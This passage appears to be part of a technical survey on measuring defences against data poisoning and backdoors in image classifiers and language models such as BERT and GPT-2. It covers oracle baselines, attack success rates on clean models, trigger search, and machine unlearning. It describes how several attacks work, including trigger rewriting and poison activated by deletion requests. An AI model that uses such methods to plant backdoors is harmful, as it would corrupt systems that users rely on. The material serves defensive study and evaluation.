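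Clean accuracy can also be higher when a filter fails than when it works. In two of the four 20% all-to-all scenarios, the filter found most of the poison, and the network had an ASR of at most 0.2% and a clean accuracy of about 88%. In the other two, the filter missed about 9,000 of the 10,000 poisoned pictures, and the network had an ASR above 86% but higher clean accuracy, at 90.3% and 90.6%. In one traffic-sign scenario, the filter missed all 75 poisoned pictures, and the network matched the oracle's clean accuracy of 94.2% but had an ASR of 89.7%.

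The undefended results are just as necessary for judging the defence. Jin and colleagues report success, meaning an ASR below 1%, in 134 of the 165 scenarios. In 29 of those, however, the attack had failed even on the undefended network, where the ASR was also below 1%. The defence therefore stopped 105 of the 136 attacks that worked without it.

A further test with the Sleeper Agent attack shows how much a mismatched baseline can exaggerate a defence's effect. The attack makes small changes to training pictures without inserting the trigger or altering any label. With the attacker's training settings, undefended networks had an average ASR of 49.1%. With the settings that Jin and colleagues normally use, the same poisoned data gave an ASR of 4.5% without a defence and 4.3% with the defence, while the oracle's ASR was 3.0%. Comparing the defended 4.3% with the attacker's 49.1% would give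 a recovery fraction of 97%, although the change of settings accounts for nearly all of the drop. Networks trained on the filtered data with the attacker's settings had an ASR of 14.1%, compared with 2.4% for an oracle, which gives a recovery fraction of 75%.

### A goal without a matching reference

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses the harder standard of A(D). The attack should fail, the filter should delete few images, and accuracy should be close to that of training on the original clean data.

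SAGE assumes that an expert has already checked a few of the training pictures. On CIFAR-10, the default is two clean pictures from each class and two poisoned ones, or 22 in all. A network trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, converts every picture into a list of features. For each unchecked picture, SAGE gives the 22 checked ones weights that grow exponentially with their similarity to it, and calculates

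poison score = weight of the checked poisoned pictures / weight of all checked pictures.

It deletes the picture if the score is at least 0.5. SAGE does not train anything on the 22 pictures, so it cannot overfit to them.

All the attacks tested are clean-label attacks. Some have no trigger and aim to make the network misclassify one chosen test picture. Against three of these on CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned pictures on average and deleted 1.5% to 2.0% of the training data. These attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials without a defence and in at most 5% with SAGE.

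Four backdoor attacks were harder to stop. SAGE lowered the attack success rate from around 90% to 13% for Narcissus and to between 27% and 46% for the other three. Clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 92.8% under Narcissus and by at most half a percentage point under the others.

Han and colleagues report results without a defence but none for a network trained on clean data, so there is no baseline for judging their accuracy goal. The omission matters most for gradient matching, a triggerless attack on networks trained from scratch. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for the version of this attack that changes the images least. Deep k-NN, Meta-Sift and EPIC are competing filters.

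| Defence | Pictures deleted | Poisoned pictures among them | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 94.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 205 | 19 | 89.7% |
| SAGE | 844 | 482 | 89.8% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 24 | 89.1% |
| EPIC | 19,405 | 58 | 87.9% |

Deep k-NN deleted 0.4% of the data and left nearly all the poison in place, so its network trained on almost the same images as the undefended one, yet its accuracy was five points lower. EPIC deleted almost a hundred times as many images and lost only two points more than Deep k-NN. The five-point drop that all four defences share most likely comes from some difference in training between the defended and undefended networks, since missing data can't explain it. In the backdoor experiments, where Han and colleagues used one fixed training recipe, networks trained on SAGE's filtered data reached 93% to 95% accuracy.

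A matched control would resolve the doubt. Such a control is a clean training run with the same model, amount of data, schedule and tuning as the poisoned run. If a network trained on the original data with the defended networks' settings scored 90%, SAGE would have met its accuracy goal, but a score of 95% would mean SAGE missed the goal by five points.

### Deleting pictures or correcting them

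A filter discards poisoned images along with any useful information they contain. Some defences instead keep these images and relabel them, which brings the training data closer to that of a corrected-data oracle. However, a network predicts the new labels, and some are wrong.

Zhao and Wressnegger compared two ways of handling the images that their filter sets aside. On CIFAR-10, it sets aside between about 7,200 and 9,000 images, some 5,000 of them poisoned. Deleting these images gave an average clean accuracy of 93.3% over four attacks. Removing only their labels and letting the network supply new ones, a form of semi-supervised learning, gave 92.9% and took six times as long, but lowered the average attack success rate from 0.8% to 0.2%.

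Relabelling worked better in *Mellivora Capensis* (Pu, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Its defence, MeCa, trains a network on the CIFAR-10 images it judges clean, uses that network to relabel the rest, and then continues training on the combined set. Across eight attacks, relabelling raised average clean accuracy from 84.3% to 86.7% and lowered the attack success rate from 0.3% to almost zero. The relabelled version also trains for longer, which could account for some of the gain.

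Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Victim and The Beneficiary*, tested relabelling as one component of a larger defence that trains two networks. The Victim trains on pictures that it already classifies with confidence, which are mostly poisoned because networks learn triggers quickly. The Beneficiary, which the user keeps, trains on the pictures that the Victim classifies with less confidence. A strong form of data augmentation blends the area of each picture that most influences the network with the same area of another picture, which breaks up many of the triggers that remain in these pictures. In the second half of training, the Beneficiary also relabels the suspicious pictures and trains on them.

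The table gives averages over five attacks on CIFAR-10 as the researchers added one component after another.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| Filter only | 93.5% | 54.7% |
| Filter and augmentation | 92.5% | 15.8% |
| Filter, augmentation and relabelling | 94.1% | 7.2% |
| Complete defence | 94.1% | 0.8% |

Relabelling raised accuracy by more than the augmentation had lowered it, but it also slightly raised the ASR for three of the five attacks. Zhu and his co-authors attribute this to traces of the backdoor in the Beneficiary, which led it to give some triggered pictures the attacker's label again. The complete defence therefore subtracts the Victim's prediction from each new label, because the Victim is expected to predict the attacker's class whenever the trigger is present.

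### How a defence can pass a supposed ceiling

On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, the network with the complete defence classified clean images more accurately than the undefended network in three of four tests.

| Attack | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Blend | 95.2% | 95.0% |
| WaNet | 92.6% | 94.8% |
| SIG | 90.4% | 94.7% |

Zhu and colleagues attribute the improvement to augmentation and semi-supervised training. Their CIFAR-10 results support the role of semi-supervised training better than that of augmentation, which lowered clean accuracy there. A poisoned network's accuracy is also not an upper limit. WaNet and SIG seem to have reduced ordinary accuracy, so some of the improvement of two to four points probably just recovers what the attacks removed. For BadNets, the gain is about 14 of the 2,860 test pictures. The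 paper has no result for a network trained on clean data, so it doesn't establish that the defence beats clean training.

A defence could outperform an oracle model, because the oracle shows only what one training procedure achieves on clean data. A defence that adds augmentation, longer training or semi-supervised learning uses a different procedure, which may be better. After relabelling, MeCa scored 89.1% under one attack, while Pu and colleagues' standard network reached 87.9% on clean data.

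A defence can also beat the oracle by luck. In the traffic-sign experiments by Jin and colleagues, the defended networks beat the oracle in about a third of the 48 scenarios, once by 1.5 percentage points. Over all 48, however, the oracle averaged 94.3% and the defence 94.2%. The oracle's score ranged from 92.8% to 94.9%, although its training data hardly changed between scenarios.

### Four training runs that separate the causes

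To find out why a defence scores above or below an oracle, researchers can run both standard and defended training on both clean and poisoned data. Suppose the four networks have these corrected accuracies on triggered pictures:

| | Clean data | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 90% | 5% |
| Defended training | 93% | 91% |

Poison still lowers the defended training's accuracy by two points, from the 93% it reaches without poison. Measured against the usual oracle, the 90% in the top left, the defence has a recovery fraction of 86/85, or 101%, which makes it seem to have undone the attack completely. With 93% as the reference, the recovery fraction is 86/88, or 98%. The defended training gains the three points between 90% and 93% even when there is no poison to remove, so a user with clean data could gain them too.

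The design is equally useful when a defence does worse than the oracle. Suppose the usual oracle scores 90%, and a defended network scores 87% when trained on clean data and 86% when trained on poisoned data. The defence itself causes three points of the four-point gap, and the poison causes one.

Pu and colleagues made all four measurements on CIFAR-10, using MeCa without relabelling. The table shows clean accuracy, with ASR in brackets. The figures for poisoned data are averages over eight attacks.

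| | Clean data | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.9% (0.0%) | 85.8% (74.5%) |
| MeCa | 86.0% (0.7%) | 84.3% (0.3%) |

Under attack, MeCa is 3.6 points less accurate than standard training on clean data. About half of this gap is present even when MeCa is trained on clean data (bottom left). Without that run, the whole gap would look like attack damage that MeCa had failed to repair.

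The even split is only approximate, because the undefended networks' clean accuracy ranges from 82.1% to 92.0% depending on the attack. Two of them are about four points more accurate than the clean network. Poisoning 5% of the data is unlikely to raise accuracy that much, so the training or testing conditions probably differed as well.

Each of the other three runs is the right reference for a different question about a defended network trained on poisoned data:

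| Question | Reference |
|---|---|
| How far is the user from where they would be without the attack or the defence? | Standard training on clean data |
| How much harm does the poison still do under this defence? | Defended training on clean data |
| Is the defence better than doing nothing about these data? | Standard training on poisoned data |

Comparing the two clean-data runs shows how much the defence worsens the classifier when nobody has attacked. This matters to most users, who don't know whether their data contain poison.

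"Clean data" can mean either C or D. C is the better baseline for measuring how well a filter separated poisoned pictures from clean ones. D is better for measuring the attack's total harm, and for judging a method that tries to correct pictures instead of deleting them.

Jin and colleagues report standard training on C, on D and on the poisoned data, but not their defence on clean data. Their other results allow a good guess at how it would score. In every CIFAR-10 scenario, the filter deleted between about 3,100 and 4,200 clean pictures, however much poison there was. In the 16 scenarios where the attack had failed even without a defence, the defended networks scored between 90.6% and 91.1%. The defence would therefore probably score about 91% on clean data too, which means that nearly all of its two-point deficit on CIFAR-10 probably comes from the defence itself, not from harm left over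 from the attack.

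## Tests of clean models on the attacker's triggers

The clean models used to separate a defence's side effects from the attack's damage can also be tested on inputs containing the attacker's trigger, to measure how often they give the attacker's chosen output. This rate is often well above zero, even though nobody planted a backdoor. An oracle model therefore provides a floor for attack success rate (ASR) as well as a ceiling for accuracy. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), for example, computes ASR for a backdoored network and its clean counterpart on the same triggered inputs, and attributes only the difference to the backdoor.

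### How a clean model gives the attacker's answer

Ordinary mistakes are the simplest reason a clean model assigns triggered inputs to the attacker's target class. A CIFAR-10 network with 93% accuracy spreads its errors over nine wrong classes, so on average less than 1% of the pictures from other classes land on any one target. With only two classes, every mistake on an input from outside the target class lands on the target. *Shortcuts Arising from Contrast* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in BERT, a language model, trained without poison on three two-class tasks. SST-2 and IMDB involve classifying film reviews by sentiment, and OLID involves classifying posts as offensive or not.

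| Task | Error on ordinary text | ASR of the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| IMDB | 6.9% | 8.5% |
| OLID | 20.4% | 22.1% |

The ASR is close to the ordinary error rate in each case, so these triggers seem to have little effect without poisoning. On OLID, a defence that lowered a poisoned model's ASR to 22% would have removed the backdoor's entire effect.

Other triggers can change even a clean model's predictions. A patch can hide part of the object, as the yellow square on Gu and colleagues' traffic signs probably did, and the model may then mistake some of the images for the target class. A patch can also resemble the target class, as a patch of sky blue might when the target is "airplane". In text, a trigger can change what a sentence means. If the attacker's rewriting turns a complaint into praise, "positive" is the right label, but the tester still records a successful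 attack. *BITE* (2022) therefore checks whether poisoning preserves each text's original label.

### Rewritten sentences that fool unpoisoned networks

The highest floors come from attacks that rewrite a whole sentence. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested two of them in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*. The style attack uses a program to rewrite text in the style of poetry, song lyrics, Shakespeare or the Bible, and that style is the trigger. The syntax attack uses a particular sentence structure as the trigger. For comparison, they tested a text version of BadNets, which inserts fixed words. They trained one network on clean data and another on poisoned data, then gave both the same triggered test set.

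| Trigger | Task | Network | Clean ASR | Poisoned ASR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | SST-2 | BERT | 8.9% | 100% | 91.1 |
| Syntax | OLID | BERT | 3.8% | 99.2% | 95.4 |
| Syntax | SST-2 | BERT | 25.5% | 98.2% | 72.7 |
| Syntax | SST-2 | LSTM | 47.6% | 93.1% | 45.5 |
| Bible style | SST-2 | BERT | 80.0% | 94.7% | 14.7 |
| Bible style | Hate speech | BERT | 89.6% | 90.7% | 1.1 |

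Across all the styles, tasks and networks tested, the style attack had an ASR of 79% to 91% on clean networks. An attacker could therefore get most of the attack's success by rewriting the input, without touching the training data. Shen and his co-authors propose measuring a backdoor's strength by the difference in the last column, which they call the "attack success rate difference". They call an attack significantly overestimated when the clean ASR is more than a quarter of the poisoned ASR.

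The floor also depends on the network. The same syntax trigger on the same reviews succeeded almost twice as often on a clean LSTM, an older kind of language network, as on a clean BERT. Researchers therefore have to measure the floor on a matched control rather than reuse a figure from someone else's experiment.

Shen and colleagues say clean ASRs are high because some rewritten sentences are unlike anything in the training data and others have a new meaning that fits the attacker's label. In the poetry version of SST-2, a test for unpredictable wording flagged 21.1% of the triggered sentences, too few to explain a clean ASR of about 80% by themselves. Unusual wording also doesn't explain the results on AG News, a dataset of articles in four topics. If it did, the mistakes should be spread over the three wrong topics, but clean networks gave the attacker's topic to 80% to 87% of the restyled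 articles. The rewriting program probably leaves some common feature in its output that these networks associate with the target topic.

The difference between attack success rates on the poisoned and clean models can understate a backdoor when the trigger already works often on the clean model, because poisoning can then add little. On SST-2, the Bible style failed against the clean BERT on only 20% of the sentences. Poisoning raised the success rate by 14.7 points, nearly three-quarters of the possible increase, so the backdoor had a substantial effect. On hate speech, poisoning added 1.1 points, only about a tenth of the possible increase, so it had very little effect.

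### Scoring a repair when the floor is 25%

Suppose a sentiment classifier's target label is "positive", and a tester adds the trigger to 1,000 negative reviews. The poisoned model labels 600 of them "positive" and the clean model labels 250 "positive", so the ASRs are 60% and 25%. The poison accounts for 35 percentage points of the poisoned model's ASR. If the 600 reviews include all 250 that the clean model mislabeled, the backdoor changed the label of 350 of the 750 reviews that the clean model classified correctly, or 47%.

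A defence can remove only the 35 points that the poison added. The recovery fraction accounts for this when the clean model's ASR is the reference, but many papers implicitly use zero as the reference.

| ASR after the repair | Recovery with 25% as the reference | Recovery with zero as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 60% | 35% |
| 25% | 100% | 58% |
| 10% | 143% | 83% |

TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, scored repairs in the second way. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, define its main score, called Fidelity, as

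Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before).

If accuracy doesn't change, a repair that lowers the ASR from 60% to the clean model's 25% gets a Fidelity of 0.58. A contestant can score higher only by pushing the ASR below the clean model's or by raising accuracy. This flaw matters little when the clean ASR is near zero, as it often is for small image patches, but it would badly distort scores for rewritten text.

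Shen's difference has another weakness as a score for repairs, because it is an absolute value and doesn't show whether the defended network's ASR is above or below the clean reference. Shen's own defence, Trigger Breaker, shuffles the words in training sentences and blends the internal representations of sentence pairs. It reduced the difference for the syntax attack on BERT and SST-2 from 72.7 points to 17.7. If the clean reference stayed at 25.5%, the defended network's ASR was either 43.1%, with part of the backdoor intact, or 7.8%, well below the reference.

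For the Bible style on the same task, Trigger Breaker reduced the difference to 2.1 points. With the same clean reference as before, the defended network's ASR would still be about 78% or 82%, so an attacker could get the desired label about four times in five even though the backdoor would be nearly gone. A small difference is evidence of a good repair, but anyone using the classifier also needs to know the ASR.

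### Scores below the floor

In the example, the clean model's 250 mistakes have nothing to do with the poison. A defence that brings the count down to 100 has changed something other than the backdoor. One easy way to do so is to make the model reluctant to answer "positive" at all. Suppose the tester also adds the trigger to 1,000 positive reviews:

| | Clean model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|
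| Negative reviews labelled "positive" (ASR) | 25% | 10% |
| Positive reviews labelled "positive" | 90% | 60% |
| Correct labels on all 2,000 | 82.5% | 75% |

The defended model has a lower attack success rate (ASR) but is a worse classifier because it suppresses the target class. A defense can also suppress the target class only on triggered inputs, as Yu's InstantForget does. Its ASR was lower than that of clean retraining on two attacks.

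A low score can also occur because the network has learned to ignore the patch, as a corrected-data oracle can when only the labels are fixed. This would make the network more robust, but it wouldn't be further removal of the backdoor. To distinguish it from suppression, a researcher needs the corrected accuracy and the accuracy on genuine members of the target class, both with and without the trigger.

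Xie and colleagues report a case where this distinction matters, in a study of classifiers that receive each text with a prompt and fill in a blank with the label. In an earlier attack called ProAttack, the trigger is an ordinary question asking for the sentiment of the following sentence. Users may well type something similar by accident, so the researchers measured the false trigger rate, which is the share of texts from outside the target class that a model assigns to that class when the prompt resembles the trigger but isn't the trigger.

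On SST-2, four such prompts had false trigger rates of 78% to 99% in the backdoored BERT and 6% to 11% in the clean one. The low rates in the clean model show that the prompts themselves do not push reviews toward the target label, so nearly all of the false activations came from the poison.

Xie and his co-authors then designed an attack that responds more selectively to its trigger. On OLID, the average false trigger rate of a smaller network, DistilBERT, was 10.3% under this attack and 20.4% with clean training. They count this reduction as an advantage of the attack, but the clean network had no trigger to activate falsely, and its 20.4% is about what its ordinary error rate of 22% would produce. The poisoned network's accuracy on ordinary text was almost the same as the clean one's, 78.3% against 77.9%. It may have learned to handle the prompts better, since its training data included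 fragments of the trigger with correct labels. It may also have become less likely to give the target label whenever the prompts are present. Measuring its accuracy on texts from the target class with the same prompts would distinguish these explanations.

### A threat model that assumes the floor away

Jin and colleagues exclude from their threat model any trigger that changes the predictions of a network trained on the clean subset C. The clean-subset oracle therefore has a low ASR by assumption, which makes it reasonable to require an ASR below 1% from a successful defence.

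If the trigger by itself sends 25% of pictures to the target class, the 1% rule no longer makes sense. A perfect filter would return exactly C, but the network trained on C would have an ASR of 25% and fail the rule. Jin's stricter variant of ASR removes ordinary mistakes from the floor but not the trigger's own effect.

The vote in Jin's filter also relies on this assumption. The proof that the voting networks choose correctly requires a network trained on clean examples to get more than half of other clean examples right and to match the attacker's labels on no more than half of the poisoned ones. A trigger with a clean ASR of 25% would normally satisfy the second condition. A trigger as strong as the Bible style on SST-2 would violate it if the attacker used the same rewriting in training, because clean networks would match about 80% of the attacker's labels and vote to keep the poisoned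 examples.

### Searching clean classifiers for triggers

In the tests so far, the tester has known the attacker's trigger. Many backdoor detectors are meant for cases where the trigger is unknown, so they search a trained model for any pattern that sends most inputs to one class, and report a backdoor if they find one. This works only if the same search finds no such pattern in clean models.

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, tested image classifiers from TrojAI, some clean and some poisoned. Their method makes many noisy copies of each picture, removes the noise with a second network, and combines the classifier's answers. It then alters a picture until this smoothed classifier misclassifies it. When the classifier is poisoned, the alterations often contain conspicuous blotches of colour. A person cuts out a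 blotch, or copies its colour, and pastes the result onto other pictures as a new trigger.

Five computer-science students and researchers with no experience of backdoors used the method on 50 classifiers. Their triggers had an average attack success rate of 97% on poisoned classifiers and 6% on clean ones. Patches cropped at random from the altered pictures had rates of 8% and 3%, respectively. The participants correctly identified 89% of the classifiers as clean or poisoned.

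The 6% is a floor for this search, since the participants built their triggers from the classifier being examined. In a separate test on two clean TrojAI classifiers, the researchers report only that more than half of the patched images kept their correct label. For clean ImageNet classifiers, they report error rate instead of ASR, reasoning that a clean model has no attack to succeed. Error rate counts misclassifications into any wrong class, so those results can't be compared directly with the poisoned models' ASRs.

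A more thorough search finds stronger triggers in clean models. Reese and colleagues describe tests on traffic-sign classifiers using patches optimised for each model. Large patches in the corner of the image had a high attack success rate on clean and poisoned models alike, apparently because the network treated the patch as the main sign. Black patches and random noise in the same place had no effect, so the patch's design mattered, not just its presence.

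Small patches on the sign itself, similar to the triggers that TrojAI's attackers had used, were less reliable. In poisoned models, some of these patches were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. After the researchers removed those cases, clean and poisoned models had similar ASRs, none above 80%, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time. Clean models can be more vulnerable than this; for example, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found a patch covering 0.9% of the picture that fooled a clean ImageNet network 94% of the time.

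A detector that assumes clean models have no triggers will therefore raise false alarms. It needs a threshold based on clean models of the same design, searched with the same effort and patch size. However, a high threshold can miss weak planted backdoors. In one of the five-class ImageNet classifiers that Sun and colleagues poisoned, the original trigger had an ASR of 59% and the best reconstructed one had 68%, so a detector with a threshold of 80% would have passed that classifier as clean.

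## Retraining experiments in which only part of the poison is found

Someone who discovers a backdoor in a trained model still has to remove it, usually without knowing all the examples that caused it. A company might check a random tenth of its training data, find 50 poisoned images, and estimate that about 450 more remain.

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular examples from a model that has trained on them. Its original purpose was privacy. European law lets people ask a company to delete their data, but a model trained on those data may still contain traces of them. The surest remedy is to delete the data and retrain the model from scratch, so researchers treat the retrained model as the gold standard and look for ways to approximate it with less computation. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives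 the usual formal definition. For any set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in that set must be close to the probability that retraining does. The definition compares probabilities because of retraining noise.

This standard suits privacy because the deletion request lists all the data that must be removed. A developer's list of poisoned data is usually incomplete, so the retrained model still learns from the poison that isn't on the list.

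### Five hundred poisoned pictures, four hundred found

Goel and colleagues named this problem corrective unlearning. Let F be the part of the poisoned set P that the developer has found. The identified fraction is

α = |F| / |P|.

Deleting F and retraining gives A(C ∪ (P \ F)), a model whose training data still contain the poison that was not found. Its training data match those of the clean-subset oracle, A(C), only when α = 1.

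Goel and his co-authors score each repair by its corrected accuracy and its retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the inputs the attack was not meant to affect. For a backdoor, retained accuracy is the same as clean accuracy, and for swapped cat and dog labels it is accuracy on the other eight classes. They compare methods by the smallest α at which each reaches a chosen share, such as 90%, of the oracle's corrected accuracy. For example, a method that reaches this level with 50 of the 500 poisoned pictures identified needs an α of 0.1.

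They tested two attacks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The backdoor attack poisoned 1% of the training pictures. The other attack swapped the labels on half the pictures in each of two classes. It used cats and dogs on CIFAR-10, mislabeling 10% of the training set, and maples and oaks on CIFAR-100, mislabeling 1%. They tested only the backdoor on a third dataset, PCam, which contains microscope images of lymph nodes labeled for the presence of cancer. They varied α from 10% to 100% in steps of ten points and ran each experiment with three random seeds.

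Retraining did not help against the backdoor when the developer knew less than 80% of the poison, and knowing 80% was still not enough. On CIFAR-10, knowing 80% leaves 100 poisoned images. The smallest complete attack that Goel and colleagues tried also used 100, and it showed similar trends.

Deleting some of the poisoned pictures doesn't weaken the evidence for the backdoor, because every remaining training picture with the patch still has the attacker's label. With label swaps, deletion changes the ratio of correct to wrong labels. At first, 2,500 cats are labelled "cat" and 2,500 are labelled "dog", an even split like the one behind the malicious-noise limit. Deleting half of the mislabelled cats leaves 2,500 correct labels and 1,250 wrong ones. This probably explains why retraining worked steadily better as α increased on the label swaps but not on the backdoor.

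### An approximate method that beats retraining

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), a method that takes little compute, removed the backdoor when the developer had found only 10% of the poison. SSD shrinks selected weights without training the network further. For each weight, it estimates how sensitive the loss is to that weight, once on the found poison and once on the rest of the data. It shrinks the weight if the ratio of the first estimate to the second is above a threshold.

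The other methods in the comparison all rely on the retained data. Fine-tuning continues training on that data. Scrub alternates between pushing the network away from its old outputs on the found poison and preserving its outputs elsewhere. BadT trains the network to match the outputs of a randomly initialized network on the found poison. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for the backdoor, with retained accuracy averaged over all values of α and each method's average running time.

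| Method | Removes the backdoor at α = 10% | Retained accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | No | 90.5% | – |
| Retraining without the found poison | No | 91.3% | 50 |
| Fine-tuning | No | 91.5% | 11 |
| Scrub | No | 91.2% | 17 |
| BadT | No | 90.8% | 33 |
| SSD | Yes | 81.6% | 2 |

SSD lowered ordinary accuracy by about nine points on CIFAR-10 and about three on CIFAR-100. On the label swaps, it brought no improvement at any α. Goel and colleagues suspected that a backdoor depends on a few weights, whereas confusion between two classes is spread over many, and they tested this by checking the ratios that SSD calculates. In the backdoored network, a few weights had ratios of around 800. After the label swaps, no weight had a ratio as high as 200, so SSD had no small group of weights to shrink.

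SSD's success also depended heavily on its settings. The researchers tried 50 combinations and chose among them using a score that gave equal weight to validation accuracy and the share of found examples whose predicted class changed. A real developer could calculate this score without knowing the correct labels, but it rewards a change to another wrong class as much as a correction.

On PCam, SSD again worked when little of the poison was known, and this time Scrub did too. Scrub pushes the network away from the wrong label, and because PCam has only two classes, the only other label is the correct one.

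SSD's result shows that retraining after deleting only part of the poison does not set an upper limit on corrected accuracy. SSD did not beat the true oracle, however. When all the poison was known, retraining had the highest corrected accuracy of any method and kept the nine points of ordinary accuracy that SSD lost. Using the incomplete retraining as the reference would also make the recovery fraction meaningless. Suppose corrected accuracy is 10% for the poisoned network, 12% for the network retrained with α at 10%, 80% for the repaired network and 90% for the clean-subset oracle. The repair has recovered 70 of the 80 points lost, or 88%. Measured against the incomplete retraining, the figure would be 70/2, or 3,500%.

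All of these tests assume that the found examples are a random sample of the poison, but an attacker may be able to influence which examples get deleted. In *Hidden Poison*, Di, Douglas and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker adds points that barely affect the model while all of them are present, then requests the deletion of some of them. Retraining without the deleted points activates the attack, so the retrained model, which is supposed to be the gold standard, is worse than the model it replaces.

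### Two reference models for one deletion request

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers use "unlearning" for two different tasks. They propose "untraining" for removing the effect of the listed examples alone, where the reference is a model retrained on everything else. They reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole pattern that the listed examples represent, where the reference is a model that never trained on any instance of the pattern. They count corrective unlearning and backdoor removal as unlearning in this sense. In the notation used here, the reference is A(C ∪ (P \ F)) for untraining and A(C) for unlearning.

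They explain the difference with a measure of memorisation. For a training example x with label y, the memorisation score is

P(a model trained with x predicts y for x) − P(a model trained without x predicts y for x).

A picture of a cat mislabeled "chair" has a high score, because no model would classify it as a chair without training on that label. A picture with the attacker's patch should have a score near zero, because the network learns the same response from the other 499 poisoned pictures. Perfectly untraining a few such pictures therefore fully meets the privacy standard but leaves the network almost unchanged, with its backdoor intact.

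The choice of reference also determines which tests make sense. Membership inference, a common privacy test, uses a model's loss on an example to infer whether the example was in the training data. A network could pass this test on the 50 deleted pictures and still respond to the trigger.

The second reference exists only if someone can identify the training examples that carry the pattern. Researchers can do this in a poisoning experiment because they made the poison. Triantafillou and her co-authors leave out general abilities, such as detecting edges in pictures, which a network may learn from many different examples.

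### Repairs when the developer knows all the poison

If the developer has found every poisoned example, the only remaining question is whether a method that uses less computation can match retraining. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight such methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, giving each the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. They ran the tests on a ResNet-18 image classifier for CIFAR-10 and on the language model GPT-2, which they had trained to judge film reviews.

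Their clearest figures come from an attack meant to lower accuracy on all test pictures. The attacker chooses a bad set of weights for the network, then slightly alters some training pictures, without changing their labels, until the updates they would cause at those weights cancel the updates from the clean pictures. Training can then settle at the bad weights. The table shows test accuracy after ten epochs (passes through the data) of repair. "Clean fine-tuning" means continued training without the poison, and the last column gives its recovery fraction.

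| Poisoned pictures | No repair | Scrub | Clean fine-tuning | Retraining | Recovery, clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 81.7% | 85.5% | 87.7% | 89.2% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 77.2% | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.2% | 86% |
| 1,250 | 69.6% | 84.2% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 87% |

Clean fine-tuning undid most of the damage from this attack, so "fails" in the title means here only that no method fully matched retraining. Fine-tuning only the last layers, however, left the network less accurate than it was without repair, and gradient ascent, which reverses the training steps on the poison, reduced its accuracy to chance.

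The recovery fraction rises down the table even though the repaired network gets worse. The repaired network is 1.5 points below the retrained network with 750 poisoned pictures and 2.6 points below with 1,250. The fraction still rises because the larger attack does so much more damage that the remaining gap is a smaller share of it.

The 0.9 yardstick is too lenient here. Nine-tenths of 89.2% is 80.3%, so the network poisoned with 750 pictures passes without any repair.

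The reference accuracy may also be too low. Pawelczyk and colleagues list a retrained accuracy for each repair budget, from 87.0% at two epochs to 89.2% at ten. If these figures come from networks retrained for that many epochs, as the list suggests, retraining beat every approximate method given the same number of epochs. But none of those networks would have been trained for the 100 epochs of the standard recipe, and a fully trained oracle would probably score higher.

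The methods ranked differently against other attacks. One made the image classifier mislabel particular test pictures, and another made GPT-2 give the attacker's answer for reviews containing a chosen word. Clean fine-tuning kept good accuracy but typically failed to remove these targeted attacks. Gradient ascent worked fairly well on the image classifier but not on GPT-2. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark that also assumes the developer has identified all the poison, likewise finds that success varies with the type and setting of the attack.

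### A test whose ideal score needs no retraining

Pawelczyk and colleagues also devised a kind of poison that does no noticeable harm but is easy to trace. They add random noise ξ to some training inputs and keep a record of it. After training and repair, they take the clean version of each input and compute g, the direction in which changing the input would raise the model's loss fastest. Their score is

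I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖),

where ε is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model has no trace of the noise, g and ξ are unrelated and the scores follow a standard normal distribution around zero. A model that trained on the noisy inputs tends to have higher scores.

The tester then chooses a threshold that only 1% of unused noise exceeds. After perfect unlearning, 1% of the noise used in training should exceed it too. This reference value follows from probability theory, so finding it doesn't require training an oracle. None of the eight methods reached it on the image classifier, although most did well on a standard membership test. The noise test is therefore better at detecting leftover influence. But because the noise was harmless, a bad score doesn't show that a repaired model would misbehave.

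Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for why the repairs fall short. The first is that poison moves a model's weights much further than the same amount of ordinary data does, so a short repair can't bring them back. The second is that it moves them in directions that clean data hardly affects, so further training on such data doesn't reverse the change. Experiments with simple linear models supported both explanations. The researchers chose these models because each has a single best solution, which makes the distance to the retrained model easy to measure. It is less certain whether the explanations hold for deep networks.

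### Corruption with and without a shared pattern

SSD's mixed results on backdoors and label swaps suggest that α alone doesn't determine how hard a repair is. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) adds a second factor, regularity, meaning how much the corrupted examples resemble one another. Random label errors have low regularity, swaps between two classes are in the middle, and a patch with a fixed target label has high regularity. A few missed examples of a regular corruption are enough for the network to relearn the whole pattern, whereas a missed random error mostly affects its answer for that one picture.

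Schoepf's earlier method, Potion (2024), extends SSD by shrinking more and more weights until the network's agreement with the found poison's wrong labels drops below a preset level. This works well if the corruption depends on a few weights, as a patch backdoor seems to. The effects of random label errors are spread through the network, so Potion keeps shrinking weights until the network is badly damaged.

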